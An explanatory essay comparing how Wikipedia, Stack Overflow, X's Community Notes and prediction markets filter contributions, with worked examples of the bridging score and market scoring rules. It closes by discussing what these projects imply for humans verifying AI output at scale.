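# Why Some Collaborative Knowledge Projects Survive, and What That Implies for AI-Assisted Verification

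## Four kinds of project and what it means to survive

A collaborative knowledge project is a system in which many people produce or check information for public use without being employed to do so. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia anyone can edit, is the best-known case. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions about code. Users of the social network X write and rate Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Traders on prediction markets bet on future events, and the public can read the prices as forecasts.

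These projects have fared differently. Wikipedia outlived its rivals, while Stack Overflow now gets only a small fraction of the new questions it once did. Community Notes now accepts notes written by AI, and prediction markets keep growing although traders have manipulated some of their contracts. The reasons matter beyond these projects because some researchers hope to check AI output in similar ways.

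Wikipedia and Stack Overflow are examples of peer production, in which people make a shared good by contributing work that they choose themselves and mostly do unpaid. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler coined the fuller term, commons-based peer production. He argued, as *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025) summarises, that people know their own interests, skills and free hours, so a project that lets them pick their tasks will match people to work efficiently. But nobody can order volunteers to work on a dull article, or to check one. *Taboo and Collaborative Knowledge Production* (2023) lists subjects that Wikipedia's mostly male editors have neglected, among them women, religion and whole countries. By one estimate in *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods*, over 40% of page views on English Wikipedia went to articles weaker than their popularity would suggest.

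### Who contributes, and what the filter is

Since almost anyone may contribute, each project needs a filter, meaning the rule that decides which contributions it keeps, shows or believes.

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia on January 15, 2001, as a place to draft articles for Nupedia, an encyclopedia that only experts could edit. It soon overtook Nupedia because Wikipedia articles didn't have to pass peer review, according to *Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins* (2014). Volunteers write and correct the articles because they are interested in a subject or believe in free knowledge. They filter edits by consensus. An edit stands until another editor changes it, and editors who disagree work out their differences under written policies.

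Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow in 2008. Programmers ask narrow, practical questions, and other programmers answer without pay, partly for reputation points that unlock powers such as editing other people's posts. Users filter posts mainly by voting, but they can also close questions they find too broad or too much a matter of opinion.

X has run Community Notes since 2021. Unpaid contributors sign up to propose notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Each note gets a bridging score, which rises when people who usually disagree both find the note helpful, and only notes that score high enough appear to everyone. X says its own teams cannot edit notes. Meta has its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which it offers in the United States and has begun testing in 16 Latin American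 countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors must submit ten ratings before their ratings count.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, for instance one dollar if a named candidate wins. A price of 60 cents then implies a probability of about 60%. Unlike contributors to peer production, traders mostly take part for profit, and the price is the filter. Settlement, the decision on what happened, follows the event and determines who gets paid.

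### Three meanings of survival

A project survives in one sense if contributors keep coming, in another if its output stays accurate, and in a third if its filter resists capture. Capture means that a group takes control of the filter and uses it for its own ends while the project keeps running. The table shows what each sense would mean in practice.

| Project | Contributors keep coming | Output stays accurate | Filter resists capture |
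|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Editors join and stay | Articles agree with reliable sources | No clique of administrators dictates what stands |
| Stack Overflow | Programmers ask and answer | Top-voted answers work | No group trades votes |
| Community Notes | People write notes and rate them | The notes that everyone sees are true | No organised group of raters pushes notes through or blocks them |
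| Prediction markets | Traders keep putting up money | Events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time | Nobody profits by bending the price or the settlement |

Stack Overflow survives as an archive, but hardly anybody asks new questions there. Some 36 million answers are still online, and those about stable parts of a programming language are as correct as when programmers voted them up. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the site had the opposite problem, as contributions poured in and accuracy suffered. Its moderators banned ChatGPT's answers, which were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good", as they wrote in an announcement quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT for Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. On Croatian Wikipedia, editing continued for years while the small group of administrators in charge slanted its articles.

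Accuracy is probably the hardest of the three to measure. The classic attempt was in 2005, when Jim Giles of the journal *Nature* asked experts to look for errors in articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and they found about as many in each. Later comparisons with larger samples have typically favoured Wikipedia, according to Hill and Shaw's 2020 review of Wikipedia research, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*. But error counts don't cover what an article leaves out, and they apply only to the article as it was on the day of the count. *A Test of Time* (2024) tracked whether Wikipedia articles recognised as high quality kept that status. Some lost it, but articles were more likely to keep it if they had reached it slowly and with experienced editors involved.

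### Why checking lags behind producing

A writer can stop when a text looks right, but how it looks gives a checker little help in finding out whether it is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. A trusted filter spares most readers that work, which is much of the value of a collaborative knowledge project.

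AI has made false and misleading news very cheap to write. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading news articles, then had an AI agent check them by searching the web. An article cost about 1.5 US cents to write and 18 cents to check, roughly 12 times as much. That ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest, almost entirely because writing costs varied. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. These figures exclude human labour, and the agent could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data, so the gap is presumably wider for a newsroom.

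Human attention has not grown to match. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active professional fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ten projects opened during 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

Software development can be studied more closely because public code repositories record who reviewed what. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. For changes with no detectable trace of AI, the share that a second person formally reviewed held at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. On changes with traces of AI, they fell to 36%. Comments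 are only a rough proxy for attention, since a reviewer may read closely and write nothing, but a project that reported only its review rate would not have revealed this drop.

Economic models suggest that the gap need not close by itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. Firms in the model respond by using unverified work, because slowing down is expensive. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the supply of checking can also shrink. The paper models an editor who allots reviewers' time. Cheaper drafting makes imitation easier, so the editor has to devote resources to deterring it. Reviewers then expect an hour of scrutiny to achieve less, and they offer fewer hours. This makes any loss from cheaper drafting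 larger than it would be if hours were fixed. If the cost of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, the loss is multiplied by 2/(2 − ε), where ε measures how strongly the value of verified work responds to reviewing capacity. At ε = 0.5, the loss is a third larger.

This result is a theorem, not a measurement, and it depends on the editor lacking some information. If the editor has full information in the same model, reviewing hours and verified knowledge hold steady or rise as drafting improves. The mechanism may still be relevant to Community Notes, because its raters are also volunteers and can leave just as easily.

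Mathematics looks like the exception. A computer program can check every step of a formal proof with almost no effort, whereas no such program exists for a news story or a post on X. OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs in August 2026. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compared the size of these proofs with that of the formal statements of what they prove, which people still have to read. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Yet the statements contained 218 purpose-written definitions, and only a specialist can judge whether those definitions capture the question mathematicians had been asking. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could make this judgment, because it would need a formal version of the informal question, and somebody would then have to judge that version.

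### Scalable oversight and the interest in crowds

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI output they could not check reliably, or fast enough, alone. Of two older definitions, the one from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) stresses limited time, and describes the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. The one from Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) stresses limited ability, and describes the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to run short of time well before they run short of ability. The lack of ability is the more awkward problem in principle because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, people most want AI's help where human judgement is unreliable, yet they need that judgement to know whether the help is any good.

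Collaborative knowledge projects have faced a version of this problem for decades. Very few Wikipedia readers check an article's sources, and no editor could check them all. Readers rely on a rule that combines the partial judgements of many people, any one of whom may be careless or partisan. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) applies this idea to AI, for questions beyond any single expert, where a specialist may be able to say only that a particular answer is wrong. Its method combines many of these weak judgements with a few full ones to produce an unbiased estimate of how well an AI system performs.

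Community Notes has attracted attention for the same reason. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and people both write notes, while only people rate them. It warns that a flood of AI-written notes could overwhelm the raters, and proposes scalable oversight as a remedy, for instance by having AI systems argue for and against a note before a person rates it. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research group Forethought, includes an idea for something like Community Notes that would cover misleading content anywhere on the internet, not just on X.

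Wikipedia is also a practical case to study because it has run in public for 25 years, whereas Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. However, Hill and Shaw, who have followed the research since 2008, wrote that little is known about when findings on Wikipedia's organisation apply elsewhere.

### The evidence and its weak points

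Theory can show what a filter would do if people behaved as the model assumes, but they may not. Historical comparison looks at projects that lasted and projects that died, but these differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Long-run records, such as Wikipedia's complete edit history, cover years and millions of actions but give little evidence of why people acted. A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as the launch of ChatGPT, in place of random assignment. It comes closer to identifying a cause, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

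Data from live systems show how people behave when the stakes are real, but the company that runs the system decides what to release and may change the rules partway through. Controlled experiments assign people at random and provide the best evidence about cause. Their participants usually work for an hour or so, often for pay, on material the researchers chose. These experiments can measure accuracy but can hardly show whether volunteers would still take part in five years.

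Historical comparison is also prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. Someone who studies only Wikipedia may conclude that it succeeded because anyone can edit it, without learning whether failed encyclopedias were just as open. This mistake is easy to make because Wikipedia gets so much scholarly attention. Hill and Shaw counted more than 6,000 publications with "Wikipedia" in the title, and most people could not name one of its early competitors.

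In *Almost Wikipedia*, Hill (2011) tried to correct for survivorship bias by studying eight early attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia, including the failures, through archives and interviews with their founders. Including the failures removes much of the bias, but the sample is still small. With one success among eight, every trait that Wikipedia had and the other seven lacked explains the outcome equally well, and nobody can repeat the history with one trait changed. Hindsight can also bias founders' explanations of why their projects failed. Hill presented his findings as propositions and planned to test them later on a separate quantitative dataset. Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Community Notes and prediction markets are not a random sample either, because they are known for having grown large.

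## How the filters work in theory: consensus, bridging scores and prices

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Community Notes and prediction markets each use a different rule to combine many people's partial judgements into a single decision. Each rule gives good results only under certain conditions. Theory helps to separate those conditions, because a real project that fails usually has several problems at once.

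### Consensus and the cost of a revert

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its articles, and almost any reader can restore an earlier one in a click or two. Editors call this a revert. If a vandal spends a minute replacing a paragraph on the causes of the First World War with a joke, an editor who comes across it can restore the paragraph in about five seconds, so one editor can undo the work of a dozen vandals.

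Quick reverts also shrink the vandal's reward. If each minute a bad edit stays up is worth v to the vandal, the edit stays up for T minutes, and writing it takes effort c, then vandalism is worthwhile only when v × T is greater than c. Editors can deter vandals by keeping T short, without identifying or punishing anyone. Letting anyone edit lowers c, which invites damage, but it also adds people who can repair it, which shortens T.

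This argument accounts for the click needed to revert a bad edit, but not for the work of noticing it. Anyone can recognise a joke, but a false date of birth, cited to a book that few libraries hold, takes a minute to insert and perhaps an afternoon to refute, which gives the vandal the advantage. The theory therefore predicts that a wiki will handle obvious vandalism well and careful hoaxes badly. Fluent machine-written text probably increases the hoaxer's advantage, because it makes hoaxes easier to write.

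Reverts cannot settle a dispute between sincere editors either, because each side can undo the other's work just as easily. English Wikipedia therefore bars editors from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours, and expects them to argue on the article's talk page instead. By convention, the last version that editors had accepted stands while they argue, so an editor who forces in a new claim gains nothing by prolonging the argument. Exceptions include damaging claims about living people that lack a good source, which editors should remove at once.

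The drawback of this convention is that it protects old mistakes. If a discussion ends without agreement, the old text usually stays, so someone who likes an existing error needs only to keep disagreeing. An edit also counts as accepted if nobody objects. The lack of objections is decent evidence that the edit is sound if thousands of people watch the article, but no evidence if nobody reads it. And where one faction supplies most of the active editors and administrators, as on Croatian Wikipedia, the rule will enforce that faction's consensus.

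### Votes and reputation

Stack Overflow generally ranks answers by votes rather than by discussion. Each user can vote an answer up or down, and every vote has the same weight. Under the site's long-standing rules, an upvote gives the answer's author ten reputation points and a downvote takes away two. The asker can also accept one answer, which gives its author 15. Votes also determine who can police the site, because users gain privileges as their reputation grows. At 2,000 points a user can edit other people's posts without review, and at 3,000 a user can vote to close questions.

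The classical case for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and adding voters makes it more reliable still. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

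Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the theorem assumes equally competent, independent voters and a single dimension of truth, and that these conditions rarely hold. Programming comes closer to meeting them than most subjects, because a voter can run the code to see whether it works. Independence is more doubtful, because voters see an answer's score before they vote. The top answer also gets the most readers, so an early lead tends to grow. An answer that was right in 2012 may still be at the top after the programming language has changed.

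Reputation adds the assumption that people who have pleased voters have good judgement in general. A high score is only weak evidence for this. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes still earns its author two points, so users can gain points by posting a lot, even if most voters reject their answers. A user who earned 3,000 points from posts about spreadsheets can also vote to close a question about databases.

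### The bridging score, step by step

Counting votes works badly on political posts, where people may rate a note by whether it helps their side. Birdwatch, as Community Notes was first called, initially recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Any camp that supplied 84% of the ratings could therefore get its own notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a model that explains each rating as a sum:

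predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is across all notes. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a single axis of opinion. If they are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. The note intercept, which serves as the bridging score, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the rater's generosity and shared opinion.

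The algorithm positions raters using only their ratings, without labels for left or right. It starts with small random factors, predicts every existing rating, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the squared errors, repeating this until the numbers hardly change. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together, though which camp gets the negative numbers is arbitrary. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) fitted a version with two axes to 212.9 million public ratings in about three hours on a single graphics processor.

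The technique, called matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems. Film sites use it to show people what others with similar tastes enjoyed, while Community Notes uses it to discount approval that comes from similar tastes.

A small example shows the effect. Take an overall mean of 0.2, four raters with intercepts of 0, three of them with a factor of −1 and one with a factor of +1. Leave out any penalty in the fitting for now. Suppose the three raters at −1 find a note helpful and the rater at +1 does not. Writing i for the note intercept and f for the note factor, the model must satisfy

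0.2 + i − f = 1 for the three raters at −1, and 0.2 + i + f = 0 for the rater at +1.

Adding the two equations gives i = 0.3 and f = −0.5. The note has 75% approval, but it fails because its score, i, is below the required 0.4. If all four raters find a note helpful, both equations equal 1, so i = 0.8 and f = 0, and the note passes.

If another hundred raters at −1 approve of the first note, its approval rises to 99%, which would have easily satisfied the old 84% rule. But their ratings only repeat the first equation, so the intercept remains 0.3, whereas approval from the other camp could raise it.

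The mean of 0.2 is realistic. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on all its public ratings and obtained 0.17 (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The average rating is much higher, since nearly 60% of ratings are "helpful". The two differ because the "overall mean" is a fitted constant, and the model's other terms account for much of the approval.

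### Penalties, thresholds and the second pass

Many notes have only a handful of ratings, and a model with this many free numbers would fit them too closely. The algorithm therefore minimises the squared errors plus a penalty that pulls every number towards zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty was the sum of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor.

The pull matters most for notes with few ratings. Goyal and colleagues show that, with the factors held fixed, a note's score is the sum of its adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty. An adjusted rating is the rating minus the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the factor product. Four adjusted ratings of 0.8 give 3.2/(4 + 0.15), or 0.77, while forty give 0.80. Li and Bakker (2026) stress in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that a note posted late collects fewer ratings and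 so scores lower, even if it is just as good.

Penalising intercepts five times as heavily as factors has a larger effect. Suppose only the three raters at −1 have seen a note, and all of them like it. An intercept of 0.8 with a factor of 0 would fit their ratings perfectly, and so would an intercept of 0 with a factor of −0.8, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the note is good or merely partisan. The heavier penalty on intercepts makes the model attribute most of their approval to partisanship, and with the 2022 settings the intercept comes out at about 0.13. Wojcik and colleagues chose the settings because they considered it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one.

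In their version, a note was shown if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labelled "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if the intercept was −0.08 or below. Notes in between were labelled "Needs More Ratings". These two thresholds are still the core of the rule, but X has since added a test on the factor, which must be below 0.5 in absolute size. The first note in the example has a factor of exactly −0.5, so it would fail that test too. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current system also requires a minimum balance of helpful ratings and runs variants of the model for particular topics and groups.

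The algorithm also screens the raters. After a first fit, it compares their early ratings with the provisional verdicts, drops raters who matched fewer than about two thirds of those verdicts, and fits the model again. Together with similar tests for people who write notes, this removed roughly half of the raters in 2022. The screening is circular because it assumes that the first fit was mostly right. If enough raters are dishonest, they shift the provisional verdicts and the screening no longer catches them. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this happened once roughly 12% of raters were consistently dishonest.

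### What the model assumes about raters

The formula includes only one axis of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by fitting models with one, two and three axes and predicting ratings they had held back. A second axis reduced the prediction error by 6%, and a third by only 0.3%. They interpret the main axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They based these labels on where topics fall along each axis, but the improvement in prediction doesn't depend on the labels.

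A note may then unite left and right while dividing people who trust official sources from people who do not. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also barely split raters on trust, and 11.7% of those that split them most on trust. Adding a second axis would not by itself get such divisive notes published. Their intercepts were also low in the two-axis fit, and some may be less helpful. Someone would still have to decide whether a note should bridge both divides or only one.

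The model also treats all raters as equally informative once it has allowed for leniency and opinion, so a careful reader of sources and someone who rates at random have the same influence on the intercept. Goyal and colleagues found that it backfires to give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. The most predictable raters include strict partisans and people who call every note helpful.

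Their alternative multiplies the note intercept by a sensitivity for each rater, which measures how closely that person's adjusted ratings follow note quality as estimated from everyone's ratings. The median rater keeps almost exactly the standard weight, while the lowest 1% get less than half of it. On heavily rated notes, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the standard model. Accuracy was measured against each model's own later estimate, so a model that converged quickly on a wrong estimate would also score well. But in simulations where each note's true quality was known, the method's estimates were also closer to that quality.

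New raters are a weak point because the penalty keeps their factors near zero until they have rated enough notes. The model therefore treats them as neutral and cannot attribute their approval of a note to shared opinion, so a committed partisan with a new account may for a while have as much influence as an impartial rater.

Finally, the method needs enough ratings from both sides. Truong and colleagues simulated 2,000 honest raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% of them unpublished in every condition they tried, even with honest raters. The sparse simulations also used notes and raters with different characteristics from those in the first, so sparse ratings may not account for the whole difference.

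### Why agreement across camps is not truth

The bridging formula uses only ratings, with no information about the post, the evidence or the facts, so whether a high score means a note is likely to be true depends on why the camps agreed.

Suppose each of two camps approves of 60% of true notes and 10% of false ones. A true note is then 6 times as likely as a false one to be approved by a given camp. If the camps make their mistakes independently, both approve of 36% of true notes and 1% of false ones, so a true note is 36 times as likely to be approved by both. But if they read the same sources and always approve of the same notes, the second camp's approval adds no information, and a true note is still only 6 times as likely to be approved by both.

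Bridging therefore works best against errors that only one side would make. It offers little protection against a note that repeats a shared misconception, such as that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, because people in every party would believe it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

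True notes can also go unpublished because one camp refuses to accept them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud but only 6.7% of notes on immigration. Notes on immigration may be worse on average, and publication rates don't show whether they are. But the formula would produce a gap like this even if the notes were equally accurate, because hardly anyone has a political reason to reject a note about a scam.

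The filter is also difficult to check from outside. Goyal and colleagues write that there is no ground truth for note quality, and that anyone who assigned truth labels would face criticism from one camp or both. Wojcik and colleagues used a survey instead, and counted a note as informative if people who saw it agreed less with the post's main claim. This is a useful measure of persuasion, but a convincing false note would also pass. Evidence about accuracy has to come from people who check the notes against sources.

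### Prices and the market scoring rule

A prediction market does get an outside check, because at settlement the event has either happened or not. Before then, traders who think the event is more likely than its price implies can expect to profit by buying "yes" shares, and those who think it is less likely can expect to profit by buying "no" shares. Their trades move the price towards their beliefs. People who are more confident or richer move it more, so the price can be read as a probability only if people with more money also tend to know more.

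In a small market, a trader may find nobody to trade with. An automated market maker solves this problem with a program that always quotes a price. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It keeps track of the number of "yes" shares (q1) and "no" shares (q2) that traders have bought, and computes

cost = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)).

A trader pays the cost after the purchase minus the cost before it. The price of a "yes" share is e^(q1/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the two prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

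Let b be 100, let each winning share pay one dollar, and start with no shares sold. The price is 0.5 and the cost is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. To push the price to 0.8, a manipulator must make e^(q1/100) equal to 4, which takes 138.6 "yes" shares. The cost is now 100 ln 5, or 160.9, so the manipulator pays the difference, about $91.60.

If the true chance is still 0.5, those shares are worth $69.3 on average, and the manipulator can expect to lose $22.3. A trader who knows the true chance can buy 138.6 "no" shares for $47.0 and bring the price back to 0.5. These shares are also worth $69.3 on average, so the trader can expect to gain $22.3, the same amount the manipulator can expect to lose.

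If the true chance had been 0.8 all along, the first buyer would have been an informed trader with an expected gain of $19.3. The sponsor pays for such gains, but with two outcomes it can lose at most b ln 2, here $69.3. That maximum loss is in effect its budget for buying information. Raising b to 1,000 would multiply every dollar figure in the example by ten.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a different pricing rule, the constant product rule, used by Manifold, a platform where people bet mostly for reputation and charity. Manifold's program holds reserves of "yes" and "no" shares. When a trader buys "yes", the program adds one share of each kind to the reserves for each unit spent, then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value. With 100 of each in reserve, a trader who spends 100 gets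 150 "yes" shares and moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If the true chance is 0.5, the trader's expected loss is 25, similar to the loss under Hanson's rule.

Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money platforms, use order books instead. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and the exchange matches them, so no formula fixes the cost of moving a price. To push a price from 50 to 80 cents, a manipulator has to buy every share on offer below 80. Suppose the event's true chance is 50%. If traders are offering 10,000 shares at an average of 65 cents, buying them costs $6,500 and the expected loss is $1,500. If they are offering only 100 shares at that average, buying them costs $65 and the expected loss is $15.

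### When manipulators make prices more accurate

Manipulation may attract the people who will correct it, because they gain what the manipulator loses. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea developed this idea in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). In their model, one trader wants the price to be near some target, for example to make a candidate look strong. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present and roughly what price the manipulator tends to want, but not the exact target.

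Other market participants allow for the push they expect from a manipulator, so on average it does not move the price. The part they cannot predict acts like random trading. It makes the overall order flow harder to interpret, so informed traders can place larger bets without revealing what they know. This makes information more profitable, so traders spend more on acquiring it, and the price can become more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

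For this to work, the subsidy has to exceed the cost of the research. In the example with b = 100, nobody would spend $30 researching the true probability to win $22.3. A manipulator may accept a loss if the misleading price brings in more money elsewhere, such as through campaign donations. Small markets are therefore cheap to distort and hardly worth correcting. Informed traders also need enough money to outweigh the manipulator and enough time to act before the public reads the price.

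Traders must also recognise that the price may be wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi explain why later trades may not quickly undo manipulation, contrary to the usual view in the literature. Many traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who believed the chance was 0.5 and sees a price of 0.8 may suspect that others know something, revise their estimate to 0.65, and sell only until the price falls to that level. Half of the distortion then remains, even though the manipulator is no longer active. Their model predicts that prices recover only partly, and recover better in markets where there are more traders and they have less reason to learn from the price. The results of their field experiment on Manifold were consistent with this, with effects still visible after 60 days.

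Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on contracts being settled honestly. Informed traders bet against a distorted price because they expect to be paid when the outcome is known. If a manipulator can influence the ruling on the outcome, contracts that should have lost may pay out at the expense of the traders who were right.

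## Comparing encyclopedias: the attempts before Wikipedia and the rivals since

Easy reverts help a wiki only if people write articles and watch over them. Hill wrote in *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production* (2013) that the vast majority of attempts at peer production never attract a second contributor. Several of the eight early encyclopedias he studied built lasting communities, but only Wikipedia grew huge. The dates below come from Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report on a talk Hill gave that October.

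| Project | Years active, as of 2011 | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Interpedia | 1993–94 | Participants from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups |
| The Distributed Encyclopedia | 1997–98 | A restrictive licence on its articles |
| Everything2 | 1998 onwards | Money, and attention from the technology news site Slashdot |
| h2g2 | 1999 onwards | A name from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and backing from the BBC |
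| The Info Network | 2000–03 | A teenage founder, the programmer Aaron Swartz |
| Nupedia | 2000–03 | Expert authors and a seven-step review |
| GNUpedia | 2001 | Roots in the free-software movement |
| Wikipedia | 2001 onwards | Pages that any reader could edit |

Robert Fernandez, who was an editor on Everything2 before he joined Wikipedia, points out that several of the other projects looked better placed than Wikipedia in 2001.

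Hill recorded 11 interviews with founders, each between 30 minutes and three hours long, and read about 3,000 pages of archive material. He wanted to know why Wikipedia attracted so many volunteers and the others did not. His study therefore concerns survival in the sense of attracting contributors, and barely covers accuracy or capture.

### Hill's propositions

In the 2011 talk, Hill offered four reasons for Wikipedia's success, and he kept three of them in his 2013 paper. The first is that Wikipedia had a familiar goal. Most potential contributors had used an encyclopedia, so they knew roughly what an article should look like and could guess many of the rules. Hill said that anyone who understands how encyclopedias are written basically understands Neutral Point of View, Wikipedia's policy against taking sides.

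Other founders were more ambitious. One told Hill that the plan was to "figure out what a reference work online looks like". Everything2 accepted almost any kind of writing on any subject, and one of its longest-running arguments was over the merits of a poem about a McDonald's dessert. Fernandez found this openness intoxicating, but it left newcomers unsure what to write.

Familiarity is hard to separate from usefulness, though. Encyclopedias have short, factual articles on separate subjects because readers find that format useful. A project that abandoned the format may have lost contributors because the result was less useful, not because it was unfamiliar.

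Hill's second reason, which he left out of the 2013 paper, is that Wikipedia's founders spent their effort on articles instead of software. Wikipedia was the only one of the eight projects that did not build its own technology. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and nobody devoted to writing articles. A viewer's notes on a later version of the talk, *Wikimania 2012* (2018), mention a project with 200 people, three competing pieces of software and nothing but test content. One founder had assumed "content was the community's job", then found there was no community. Wales and Sanger asked people for articles, and the first articles drew in more writers.

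The focus on technology may be a result of failure rather than a cause, because a founder whose project has no writers has little to do except improve the software.

The next reason is that Wikipedia was easy to contribute to. In its early years, a reader who noticed a typo could fix it without logging in and never had to come back. Such small contributions added up to articles. Most of the other projects required newcomers to offer something more substantial, which took more time and confidence.

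Finally, Wikipedia's articles had no visible owner. Wikipedia records who made every change, but a reader has to search an article's history to find out who wrote a given sentence. On Everything2, the author's name appeared at the top of each piece, and other users' votes earned the author points and levels. Many founders expected such recognition to motivate people. Hill argues that weak ownership did more for Wikipedia, because people are more willing to change a text that doesn't seem to belong to someone else, and less afraid that their own contribution isn't good enough.

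Stack Overflow is a strong counterexample if the claim is meant to hold for all peer production. It puts names and reputation scores on every answer, and programmers still wrote tens of millions of them. The difference may be that one person can write a complete answer to a narrow programming question in ten minutes, whereas an encyclopedia article on France needs many people to revise each other's work. If so, weak ownership matters most where contributors have to share a text.

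According to Fernandez, Hill found that none of the other seven projects had more than two of the three traits in the final list. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the combination had no effect on success and exactly one of the eight projects had it, there would still be a one in eight chance that this project was the winner. That would be true even if Hill had named the combination in advance, but he found it after he knew which project had won. The traits also overlap, since the same wiki software made editing easy and made authors' names less visible.

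### Nupedia and Wikipedia

Nupedia and Wikipedia are the most informative pair in the sample. Wales and Sanger started both, Wales's company Bomis paid for both, and both aimed to be a free general encyclopedia. A familiar goal therefore cannot explain why Wikipedia replaced Nupedia.

Nupedia opened in March 2000 and wanted its editors to be experts, with few exceptions holding PhDs. An article had to pass through seven steps:

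1. An editor assigned the topic to an author.
2. The editor found a lead reviewer.
3. The lead reviewer assessed the draft.
4. Other reviewers commented in an open review.
5. Lead copyeditors corrected the language.
6. Other volunteers could join in an open round of copyediting.
7. The editors gave final approval and prepared the text for the web.

According to Reagle's *The many (reported) deaths of Wikipedia*, authors had completed only two articles by the end of 2000. Wales compared the process to being back in graduate school.

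Sanger proposed a wiki to Nupedia's mailing list on January 10, 2001, and the wiki opened five days later. Nupedia's volunteers were lukewarm, and Wales feared that visitors would fill it with "complete rubbish". Reagle, who later reconstructed the first ten thousand edits, found a lot of poor writing, but contributors were improving it very quickly. The wiki had 600 articles after two weeks, passed 1,000 by the middle of February and reached over 20,000 in its first year, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Nupedia (Wikipedia predecessor), 2000*. Sanger later gave lower figures, 200 after a month and 18,000 after a year. Nupedia was far behind by either count. It had finished articles on 24 topics and had about 150 more in progress when its server crashed for good in September 2003.

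A long chain of voluntary steps can lose most drafts even if each step works fairly well. If three drafts in four get through each of seven steps, only about 13% reach the end (0.75⁷ ≈ 0.13). Nupedia finished 24 of roughly 174 drafts, or 14%. The match may be a coincidence, since some authors probably dropped their drafts because Wikipedia had overtaken the project.

Wikipedia replaced Nupedia's chain of reviews before publication with review afterward. This exposed readers to more of the errors that Nupedia's founders had set out to avoid, but it also let readers correct them.

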